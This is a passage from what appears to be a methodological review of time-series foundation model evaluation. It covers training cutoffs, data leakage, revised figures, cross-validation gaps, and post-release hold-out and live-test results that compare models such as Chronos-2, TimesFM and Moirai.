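With a single cutoff, every model forecasts the same dates. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* recommends testing a model on dates after its own cutoff, which is enough for judging one model. But if a tester scores one model on everything since 2023 and another on everything since 2025, part of the difference in their scores may come from the periods rather than the models.

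Meyer and colleagues want developers to be free to train on any data, so the benchmark's designer has to guarantee that the test data are new. They argue that restrictions on training data would hold models back and would be unenforceable, because outsiders can rarely check a large training collection. They also reject a permanent training cutoff date for the whole field, because models could then never learn recent patterns.

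A valid split requires both new data and later dates. In practice, the later dates usually ensure that the data is new, because a value that did not exist when training ended is new to every model. The designer still has to check the dates, since a new archive can contain old or misdated values.

### Why the context can run later than the training data

An operator who downloads a model in October and makes a forecast on 12 November will give it demand data up to that day, but the model's parameters will still be the ones from October. A fair test can therefore include the recent data in the context, since it exists when the forecast is made.

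For that one forecast, the training data could also run to 12 November. A test that refits an ARIMA model in this way at every origin is valid. But if the same parameters are used for several origins, a model trained on data up to 12 November may have been fitted to the outcomes of a forecast that starts on 15 October. A released model has only one set of parameters, so its training has to end before the first test value, while its context can move forward with each origin.

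### A worked example

Many developers do not state a training cutoff. In that case the tester can use the release date, because a developer cannot train on values that do not exist yet. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* does this for Timestral, using the date of the commit that published the model on GitHub. The date must be the release date of the exact version tested, since a developer may later replace the parameters under the same name.

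Suppose a tester compares three models. Two have stated cutoffs in 2024, and the third has no stated cutoff but was released on 15 October 2025. The test data are daily and end on 31 December 2025, and the horizon is 28 days. The tester then wants to add a fourth model, released on 1 December 2025, also without a stated cutoff.

| Models compared | Cutoff | Test days | Separate 28-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|
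| First three | 15 October | 77 (16 October–31 December) | 2 (16 October–12 November and 13 November–10 December) |
| All four | 1 December | 30 (2–31 December) | 1 (2–29 December) |

The number of windows is the number of test days divided by the horizon, rounded down, which is how Qiao and colleagues count them. Here, 77 test days and a 28-day horizon give two non-overlapping windows, with 21 days left over. The tester could start a forecast on each of 50 days, but neighbouring windows would then share 27 of their 28 days and add little evidence.

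Adding the fourth model cuts the comparison from two windows to one. The tester can keep the two-window results for the first three models and publish the one-window results for all four separately. The tester can also wait, since the first three models gain a third window once the data reach 7 January 2026, and all four have a second window by 26 January.

Starting the test period at a model's release date is safe but often excludes usable data. TimesFM-3 came out at the end of August 2026, but the latest date Google lists for its training data is November 2023. If Google confirmed that none of the training data is more recent, testers would gain 33 months of data.

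### Other ways for later data to get in

The cutoff applies to everything that shaped the model, including validation data. Developers usually hold back these data to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, and often take them from the end of each series. In *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025) used the 24 observations after the training data for validation. For a weekly series, this puts the true cutoff almost six months after the end of the training data. A tester who fine-tunes a model or chooses its context length must also use only data from before the cutoff.

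A model's design can also reflect knowledge from after the test dates. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* points out that its point-in-time models are historical only in their training data, because the Chronos and TimesFM designs did not exist in 2009. Testing on dates after the models' release also avoids this problem.

Preparing the data can also leak future information. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before the split, separating it into trend and season, or calculating summary features from it. In *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, Ahmed (2026) calculates the scale for each forecast only from values available at its origin, and fills gaps only by carrying earlier values forward. If the last reading on Sunday is missing and the operator fills it with the average of the readings on either side, the context contains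 information from Monday's first reading.

Covariates, the extra variables that some models accept as input, need the same check. A promotion is a fair input if the shop had planned it by the forecast origin. A forecast made on Sunday can use that day's weather forecast for Monday, but not Monday's actual temperature. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses averages over the whole current day. It can't be run before midnight, so staff who start work at nine get a forecast for the same day.

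Versions of a test series at other frequencies must also stop at the cutoff. Many databases date a monthly figure by the first day of the month, so a total labelled 1 October covers demand up to 31 October. If a model in the worked example had trained on that total, the test could not start until 1 November. The tester should use the end of the last period that the training data cover, not the last label.

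### Figures that change after publication

Statistical agencies revise many of their figures, so the value in today's database may differ from the one forecasters had at the time. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite earlier research in which revisions to GDP growth averaged more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A test that uses today's figures as input can therefore leak later information even if all the observation dates are before the forecast origin.

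The remedy is to use data vintages, which are copies of a dataset as it stood on particular dates. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of them called ALFRED. Each record has a value x, the date v on which it became current and the date u on which it stopped being current. For a forecast made on date o, Ahmed selects the record for which

v ≤ o ≤ u

Suppose an agency reports on 7 February that employment rose by 150,000 in January, and changes the figure to 120,000 on 7 March. A forecast made on 28 February should use 150,000. A forecast made on 31 January cannot use either figure, because the agency has not yet published one.

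The tester also has to decide which version counts as the outcome. A January forecast of 125,000 misses the first figure by 25,000 and the revised one by 5,000. Ahmed proposes scoring against both the first published value and the value in force a fixed time later, 180 days by default. The delay also affects training, because the 180-day value for January does not exist until 6 August and a model trained in June cannot learn from it. The procedure is carefully designed, but Ahmed has tried it only on synthetic data, so it does not yet show how much revisions change the scores of foundation models.

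A global cutoff does not solve this problem, because revisions can enter through the context. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) forecasts American economic indicators for January 2025 to June 2026 from the preceding 240 months. The inputs and outcomes both come from the August 2026 edition of the database, so the inputs include revisions published long after December 2024. Every method received the same inputs, so the revisions probably affect the methods' ranking less than their apparent accuracy.

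Using old vintages as input does not make an old test valid either because, as Ahmed points out, it cannot remove what a pretrained model has already learned from later data.

### When to leave a gap

If all the training data come before the test period, the tester usually needs no gap between them. A gap is needed when the model is trained to predict totals or averages over several days. For example, a 28-day demand total that starts on 10 October runs to 6 November, so it cannot be a training target if the test starts on 16 October. If a developer gives only the month or year of the training cutoff, the test should start after that month or year ends.

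Gaps matter more when the training data also continue after the test period. In blocked cross-validation, the tester divides a series into blocks of consecutive dates, tests on one block and trains on the others. Some training examples then contain test values. Let p be the length of the context, h the horizon, and a and b the first and last dates of the test block. A training example with origin o has inputs from o − p + 1 to o and targets from o + 1 to o + h. It overlaps the test block if

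a − h ≤ o ≤ b + p − 1

With a context of 14 days, a horizon of 7 days and a test block from day 101 to 107, the tester has to remove the examples with origins from day 94 to 120. The gap after the block grows with the length of the context. For Chronos-2 at its longest context, the gap would be more than 11 months on hourly data.

Removing these examples may not be enough, because an unusual period can extend beyond the block. If demand is high on the last test day because of a heatwave, it is probably high on the next day as well. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a version that tests one observation at a time and drops l observations on each side of it. To test day 50 with l = 3, the model trains on days 1 to 46 and from day 54 onwards. The right value of l depends on how quickly the correlation between days fades. If the test day falls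 in a recession, a short gap will still leave other days from the same recession in the training data.

With a global model, the tester has to exclude the same dates from every series in the training data. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) considers data on 20 units, such as regions, over seven periods. If a researcher splits the 140 observations at random, the training data will include other periods for the test units and other units for the test periods. Holding out whole units still leaves indirect leakage, because the training data includes other units from the test periods.

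### The case for ordinary cross-validation

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, show that ordinary K-fold cross-validation can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own recent values, if the models' errors are uncorrelated. This method divides the examples at random into K groups and tests on each group in turn after training on the rest, so their result means that tests don't always have to respect time order. In their experiments, it compared favourably with testing on the end of the series and with methods that leave gaps.

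Suppose demand follows yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where each shock εₜ is unrelated to the others. A model that receives yₜ₋₁ and has learned the right coefficient can explain all of yₜ except εₜ, and the shocks on other days do not help predict εₜ. The examples then behave almost like independent observations, so the tester can shuffle them before splitting.

The condition fails if the model is too simple. If demand also depends on the value from two days earlier and the model ignores it, the errors on neighbouring days will be correlated, and cross-validation will overestimate the model's accuracy. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking for this with the Ljung-Box test, a standard test for correlation over time. They note that the result applies only to stationary series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. They still prefer ordinary cross-validation for short series, where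 holding out the end would leave too little data for training.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that some bias remains even if the condition holds. Let μ be the best possible prediction, ε the shock, so that y = μ + ε, and ŷ the prediction from a model trained without this example. The squared error is

(y − ŷ)² = ε² + 2ε(μ − ŷ) + (μ − ŷ)²

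Cross-validation is unbiased only if the middle term averages zero. In the demand example, yₜ contains εₜ and is also the input for predicting yₜ₊₁. If that later example is in the training data, εₜ affects the estimated coefficient and therefore the prediction ŷ. The bias can differ between models and change which one scores best. It disappears as the series gets longer, so it is a reason for caution mainly with short series, for which Hewamalage and colleagues also recommend cross-validation. Lusompa does not estimate the size of the bias.

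Shared shocks are a more serious problem for global models. Write the error for series i on day t as

eᵢₜ = sₜ + uᵢₜ

where sₜ is a shock common to all the series, such as a heatwave, and uᵢₜ is particular to one of them. If both are unrelated from day to day, every series passes the Ljung-Box test. But errors on the same day are correlated across series, and random groups will put one substation's Monday in the test data and its neighbours' Monday in the training data. With many neighbours, the average of their errors is close to sₜ. If the correlation between series is 0.3, a model that knew sₜ could reduce its mean squared error by up to 30 per cent without forecasting any better in real use.

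A linear model with a few coefficients cannot store a separate shock for each day, so Bergmeir and colleagues' result may still be a good guide for it. A large network could store many shocks and might identify the day from the context. The tester can avoid this problem by keeping all the series for a given day in the same group, as long as the common shocks do not last beyond a day.

K-fold cross-validation cannot test a model that is already public, because it requires training the model K times. It is useful to developers who want to choose settings using data from before the cutoff.

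### What the rule costs

The test period is short when the models are new, and the wait for enough test data depends on the frequency of the data. M4 used horizons of 18 months for monthly series and six years for yearly ones. For a model released in October 2025, an 18-month forecast of whole months would run to April 2027, and a six-year forecast of whole years to the end of 2031. Benchmarks that apply the rule will therefore contain mostly hourly, daily and weekly data for some time. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) notes that real series keep producing new values, so the supply of test data grows.

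A short period also covers few kinds of conditions. The two windows in the worked example include no summer heatwave and end before Christmas. Adding more series does not make up for this, because the effective number of independent series hardly rises if they all share the same weeks.

Older models are at a disadvantage too. In the worked example, the models with 2024 cutoffs have no information about 2025 beyond what is in their context. Someone choosing a model to download today should count that against them, because they would be just as out of date in use. A researcher comparing designs should not, because the newer model may win only because its training data is more recent. Retraining both designs on the same data would make the comparison fair, if the budget allows.

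Scores from different editions of a benchmark are not directly comparable. If the best MASE falls from 0.8 in the spring edition to 0.7 in the autumn, the models may have improved or the autumn may have been easier to forecast. Running the spring models again on the autumn data gives a fair comparison. Dividing each score by that of a simple method, such as the seasonal naïve forecast, takes less work but only partly solves the problem, because some periods are harder for the simple method than for the models being compared.

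Old data are therefore still useful for testing models across many fields and conditions. Testers can publish results on old data next to results on data from after the cutoff, with each set clearly labelled, but they should not average the two.

### Controlling the training data instead

A developer can also make an old test set valid by controlling the model's training data. Olivares and colleagues at Amazon trained several neural networks only on the company's own retail data and artificial series. They tested the networks on series from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism forecasting contest, and concluded that classical methods were still more accurate. Since the retail data are private and do not include the test series, this design protects well against direct leakage.

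Olivares and colleagues do not show that the training and test dates are separate. They give the lengths of the retail series, up to 1,857 days (about five years), but no calendar dates. If the series end in 2025, they begin in 2020 and share no dates with M4, though the model would have trained entirely on data from after the test. If they end in 2018, they overlap with the last years of M4. Grocery sales probably contain little information about most of the M4 series, and leakage would normally have helped the neural networks, which lost anyway. The missing dates are therefore a small weakness in this study, but they would matter more in a test on other shops' sales.

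Simulated series have no dates, so a model trained only on them can be tested fairly on data from any year, provided that its developers did not adjust the simulator to suit the test data. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) trains two networks purely on series from a simulator of seasonal patterns. It tests them on a group of GIFT-Eval datasets, many of which Chronos, TimesFM or Moirai had used in training. The two networks had probabilistic error scores of 0.649 and 0.656, where lower is better. They did better than TimesFM and Moirai but slightly worse than two versions of Chronos, which scored 0.621 and 0.614.

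Carriero and colleagues add information from real data without breaking the time order. They first train MACROCAST on about ten million artificial series, which takes about a day on one graphics processor. For each test date, they then fit standard economic models to the ALFRED vintage available at that date, generate new artificial series from those models, and fine-tune MACROCAST on them. The fine-tuning therefore uses no data or revisions published after the test date. MACROCAST matched or beat Chronos-2 on American economic data, and leakage cannot explain its result.

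The method is practical because MACROCAST has only one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. Each round of fine-tuning takes nine minutes, so one round for each monthly vintage over 40 years would take about three days. Carriero and colleagues consider retraining the large models this way prohibitively expensive. Controlling the training data therefore suits developers who are building a small model or comparing designs. Testing a large model that is already public still requires data from after its cutoff.

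### What an evaluation should report

*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* asks researchers to document input dates and training cutoffs separately. Together with the other routes, this suggests a short checklist:

- the exact version and release date of each model, its stated training cutoff if there is one, and whether that cutoff includes validation and tuning data
- the global cutoff, the first and last test dates, the horizon, and the number of windows that do not overlap
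- the last date of the input at each forecast origin
- the dates of the data used for scaling, smoothing and filling gaps
- the date on which each covariate became available
- the vintage of the inputs and of the outcomes, if the figures are subject to revision
- whether earlier values of the test series, at any frequency, were in the training data
- the time between each model's own cutoff and the first test date
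- the length of any gap between training and test data, and the reason for it
- any series or origins left out, and why

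## Results on data recorded after the models' release

Only a few groups have tested models entirely on data recorded after the models' release. Pretrained models have mostly beaten classical methods in these tests, but the tests cover short periods and few fields.

### Post-release hold-outs and live tests

Testers can use data recorded after a model's release in two ways. In a post-release hold-out, they wait until the outcomes are known, give each model only the data up to an earlier date, and score its forecasts. In a live test, entrants submit forecasts before the outcomes occur.

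*TS-Arena* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and three colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for live tests of energy forecasts. At the start of each round, the platform gives entrants the latest data. They must submit their forecasts before the next observation is due, which leaves less than 15 minutes for quarter-hourly data. The platform scores the forecasts once the whole horizon has passed.

Hold-outs and live tests both rule out direct and indirect leakage through the parameters, since no data from the test period existed during training. In a hold-out, however, the tester already knows the outcomes, so they could try several origins or settings and publish the most flattering result. The context may also contain figures that an agency revised after the origin. A live test prevents both problems, although the organiser still chooses which fields to cover. Preregistration, in which the tester fixes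 the design and analysis before running the models, makes a hold-out harder to manipulate but does not make it a live test.

The word "live" can be misleading. Goktas and colleagues update their live leaderboard for TempusBench, but the forecasts are for historical data. The published *TS-Arena* results for 2025 also come from a hold-out, in which the organisers ran the models retrospectively, using only rounds that followed each model's release.

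### A hold-out starting on 1 January 2026

*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 13 forecasters on seven groups of series from five fields. Four were classical methods, three were models trained separately on each dataset, and six were pretrained models. Every forecast started from 1 January 2026. The table compares the lowest average MASE of any pretrained model with the lowest of any classical method.

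| Group | Series | Horizon | Best pretrained | Best classical | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 14 days | 0.689 | 0.928 | 25.8% |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 13 weeks | 1.073 | 1.499 | 28.4% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 8 months | 0.620 | 0.746 | 16.9% |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 48 hours | 1.043 | 1.191 | 12.5% |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 48 hours | 0.895 | 1.024 | 12.6% |
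| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 48 hours | 1.155 | 1.045 | −10.6% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 14 days | 2.390 | 2.405 | No clear difference |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi decided the winners by average rank instead of average error, because a single series can dominate the average error. One electricity series, for a Danish area with almost no hydropower, was almost always zero. It raised the average MASE of two neural networks to around a million before the researchers excluded it.

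Pretrained models had the best average rank in five of the seven groups. On electricity, Theta, a classical method that combines a linear trend with exponential smoothing, ranked first. Its lead over the best pretrained models was within the margin of error, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi treat the result as a lack of evidence for pretrained models rather than proof that they are worse. On exchange rates, a test for differences in rank found no significant difference among the 13 methods, which included the seasonal naïve forecast, but with only 29 series it could have missed a modest one.

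The main weakness is that each group has only one origin. The three hourly groups cover two days, starting on New Year's Day, a public holiday in Denmark, so the electricity result may depend on how each method happened to handle an unusual day. Even the 500 series of daily page views all cover the same fortnight.

### A model released after the test dates

Only five of the six pretrained models came out before the forecast origin of 1 January 2026, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six did. *TS-Arena* dates Chronos-Bolt, which they tested in two sizes, to 26 November 2024, TimesFM 2.5 to 15 September 2025, Chronos-2 to 17 October 2025 and Moirai 2.0 to 12 November 2025. Jain and Sen introduced the sixth model, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. By then, the test periods for all the daily, weekly and hourly groups had ended, and the monthly one was ending that day.

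TimesFM-3 may not have trained on any data from 2026, since none of the real data that Google Research lists is that recent. However, testing on data recorded after release is meant to avoid relying on a developer's description of the training data. The list also does not show which data Google used to choose between versions of the model.

Without TimesFM-3, the best remaining pretrained model would still rank above every classical method in the same five groups. It leads the best classical method in these groups by at least 1.39 places in average rank, and removing one model can change the gap between two others' average ranks by at most one place. TimesFM-3 achieved the largest gain in the study, 28.4 per cent on weekly page views, but TimesFM 2.5 achieved 27.4 per cent.

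### Familiarity with a field

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first tested whether properties of the series explained the gains. They measured how seasonal and how irregular each group was, using only data from before the forecast origin. Neither property accounted for the results. Page views had almost no measurable seasonality but showed the largest gains, while exchange rates were about as irregular as page views and showed no gains.

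The makeup of the training data seems to explain the gains better. Wikipedia page views make up most of TimesFM's training data, with around 100 billion time points up to late 2023. These page views have the same source and frequencies as the test series but cover earlier dates.

Page views might suit all pretrained models. On the weekly series, for example, Chronos-2 reduced the error by 26 per cent and Moirai 2.0 by 24 per cent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against each other on every series to separate the two explanations. A difficult series is difficult for all six, so difficulty alone should not make one family rank higher. TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places above Chronos models on page views, but only 0.09 places above them in the other four fields.

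This comparison slightly favors TimesFM, because its family includes TimesFM-3, from August 2026, while the Chronos family includes two older models. But the pattern does not depend on TimesFM-3. TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 came out a month apart, both before the test. In the published ranks among all 13 forecasters, TimesFM 2.5 is 0.32 places ahead of Chronos-2 on page views and 0.39 places behind it on the other series.

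TimesFM 2.5 had a 5 per cent lower MASE than Chronos-2 on daily page views and a 1.5 per cent lower MASE on weekly ones. On monthly page views, the two models were practically equal, although TimesFM had also trained on monthly data.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that testing on later dates prevents a model from reproducing memorised values but does not remove what it has learned about a field. A model trained on years of page views may have learned how a sudden burst of interest usually fades, and this knowledge is still useful for forecasting data from 2026.

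Limited evidence suggests that TimesFM's advantage over Chronos is larger on page views than on series from other fields. When one page-view series and one series from another field are picked at random, the advantage is larger on the page views about 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the field made no difference. The p-value is below 0.00001, but the test assumes that 2,254 series with the same starting date are independent.

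The study also shows only an association, based on one field and one company's training data. TimesFM's design might handle bursts better for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia. Chronos may not be a clean comparison either, since the widely used Monash collection also contains page views. A developer could settle the question by training the same model with and without page views and testing both versions on later page views.

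### When familiarity matters to a user

Pretraining is meant to teach a model how a field behaves, so familiarity with the field is not leakage. Page views from 2023 were available to anyone who made a forecast in January 2026, so a model that learned from them had no unfair access to the future. Someone who forecasts page views can count the full gain as a benefit of the model.

If a model is already familiar with the field it is tested on, its score may be a poor guide to its performance in other fields. A hospital forecasting admissions learns little from a model's success on Wikipedia page views, especially if the model has never trained on hospital data. An average across groups can hide weak performance in a particular field, and three of the seven groups in this hold-out are page views. Researchers comparing model designs may also credit a design with an advantage that came from the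 training data.

Users can check whether the developer's list of training data includes their field, and give more weight to test results from fields that are as new to the model as their own. If the list is incomplete, Hyndman's advice that users test models on their own data still applies.

To measure performance in new fields, a benchmark needs a combined split that holds out whole fields, and developers have to disclose enough about their training data for testers to know which fields are new. Another difficulty, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out, is that post-release tests need data that is published openly and continuously, which is also the kind developers tend to train on.

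### Live forecasts of GitHub activity

The benchmark in *Impermanent* counts new issues, proposed code changes (pull requests), code uploads and new stars in each of the 400 GitHub repositories with the most stars. Models forecast the hourly, daily, weekly and monthly counts. Each forecast starts one horizon after the previous one, so the test periods do not overlap.

In the first results, up to 12 February 2026, the four foundation models took the top four places. The table shows each model's median error divided by that of always forecasting zero events, so a score below 1 means the model did better than that baseline.

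| Model | MASE | Probabilistic error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.609 | 1.055 |
| TiRex | 0.757 | 2.270 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.786 | 2.153 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.789 | 2.341 |
| Seasonal naïve | 1.272 | 2.950 |
| Theta | 1.522 | 2.494 |

The foundation models were clearly more accurate than the classical methods by MASE. But by the probabilistic measure, even TimesFM 2.5 did slightly worse at the median than a forecast of zero, so the results are less impressive for users who need reliable ranges.

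The results also cover a short period. Hourly forecasts began on 8 February, and daily and weekly ones on 4 January, so there were at most five test periods at any frequency. The monthly forecasts start from 1 October 2025, more than two weeks before Chronos-2 became public. The organisers must therefore have produced the model's first monthly forecast retrospectively rather than live.

### A preregistered hold-out in the Nordic countries

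*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (November 2026) compares carbon-intensity forecasts from two sizes of Timestral and Chronos-2 with those from two older methods, SARIMA (a seasonal form of ARIMA) and gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees). The researcher preregistered the study, fixing and timestamping the analysis before running any foundation model on the held-out data.

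The study runs one test on the 361 origins from 2025, when leakage was possible, and another on 14 daily origins from 16 to 29 October 2026, starting the day after Timestral's release. It measures error as mean absolute percentage error, the average miss as a percentage of the outcome.

| Model | Lead over SARIMA, 2025 | Lead over SARIMA, October 2026 | Lead over gradient boosting, 2025 | Lead over gradient boosting, October 2026 |
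|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 1.31 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

All the leads are in percentage points. The foundation models were ahead in every comparison, but the researcher classified all six results from October 2026 as "not determined". The preregistered rule required a lead of at least 2.989 points, the smallest effect the test was expected to detect 80 per cent of the time. The formula is

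minimum effect = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) ÷ k × √(σ² ÷ n)

where n is the number of origins, σ² the variance of the daily differences after allowing for overlapping forecasts, k a correction for small samples, and the two t values are percentiles of the t distribution. With n = 14 and σ² = 7.65, the t values add up to 3.03 and k is 0.749, which gives 3.03 ÷ 0.749 × 0.739 = 2.99. By the same formula, detecting a lead of 1.3 points would take about 44 daily origins, and detecting one of 0.73 points would take about four months.

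The rule was probably too strict. The researcher had to estimate σ² beforehand from the differences between SARIMA and gradient boosting, which implied a standard error of about 1 point. The actual standard errors were between 0.07 and 0.46 points, and four of the six leads were statistically significant by the usual test. But two weeks in one October give a poor idea of how much the differences vary over a year, so some caution is justified.

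The study also checked whether the models' leads shrank on the new data, as they would if leakage had inflated the 2025 scores. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.39 points to a rise of 0.08, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against a large leakage effect. A modest effect could have gone unnoticed or been hidden by a difference between 2025 and October 2026.

Some of the October data were poor too. In one Norwegian zone, 54.5 per cent of the hourly values were missing and were filled in. In another, carbon intensity was constant for the whole period, so almost every method had zero error. On the six zones without filled values, the foundation models' leads were larger, at 0.98 to 1.66 points.

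The forecasts in this hold-out were made after the outcomes had occurred. The researcher has since started a daily log of forecasts made while most of the 96 hours are still in the future, but has not yet published results from it.

### Whether the rankings change

*LiveHouse-TS* ran a live test of eight foundation models on ten public data streams in June 2026 and reports that their rankings differed greatly from those on earlier benchmarks. In its summary of GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and the TIME benchmark from Qiao and colleagues, Chronos-2 has the lowest probabilistic error on all three, followed by TiRex and TimesFM 2.5. In the live test, Moirai 2.0 and Toto ranked highest, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 ranked lowest.

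The detailed scores cast doubt on this reversal. On Bitcoin prices, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 had similar percentage errors, at 1.0 and 0.8 per cent, but the probabilistic error of Chronos-2 was 14 times higher. Five of the 12 methods have probabilistic errors of 0.008 to 0.018, and the other seven, including the four classical methods, have errors of 0.099 to 0.136. Yet the percentage errors of the two groups overlap. The most likely explanation is that the developers scored the groups on different scales or different sets of forecasts.

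An appendix to *LiveHouse-TS* makes a fairer comparison by evaluating each pair of models only on forecasts that both completed. Chronos-2 again ranks first by probabilistic error in this comparison, and TiRex ranks second. The data are still narrow, since many of the streams are single series, such as the flow of the Potomac at one gauge or the daily views of one Wikipedia article.

Four models appear in several of these tests, so their order can be compared directly.

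| Test | Data | Measure | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME | Historical, many fields | Probabilistic error | Chronos-2, then TiRex and TimesFM 2.5, then Moirai 2.0 |
| *TS-Arena* | Energy, 2025 | MASE | Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM 2.5 |
| *Impermanent* | GitHub, to February 2026 | MASE | TiRex, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0, Chronos-2 |
| *LiveHouse-TS*, shared forecasts | Mixed public data, 2026 | Probabilistic error | Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM 2.5 |

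Chronos-2 and TiRex lead on the historical benchmarks and in two of the three newer tests. In the third, GitHub, Chronos-2 comes last of the four models, but the other three are less than a tenth of a rank apart.

The gaps between the leading models in *TS-Arena* are small as well, and their order is much less clear than their advantage over simple methods. The paper uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a model gains points by beating others in the same round. Chronos-2 has 1,289 points and TimesFM 2.5 has 1,240, so Chronos-2 would be expected to win about 57 per cent of the rounds between them. It would be expected to win about 89 per cent against the seasonal naïve forecast, which has 922 points.

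The evidence from newer models is mixed. The larger Timestral model leads the historical benchmarks and also had a lower error than Chronos-2 in the Nordic hold-out, at 8.01 per cent compared with 8.49. Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 beat Chronos-2 on all three historical benchmarks, even when it used only each series' own past, but in the hold-out by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, the average ranks over the seven groups were almost equal, at 5.62 for TimesFM-3 and 5.59 for Chronos-2. If the five fields count equally, so that page views no longer make up three-sevenths of the average, Chronos-2 leads by 5.71 to 5.87.
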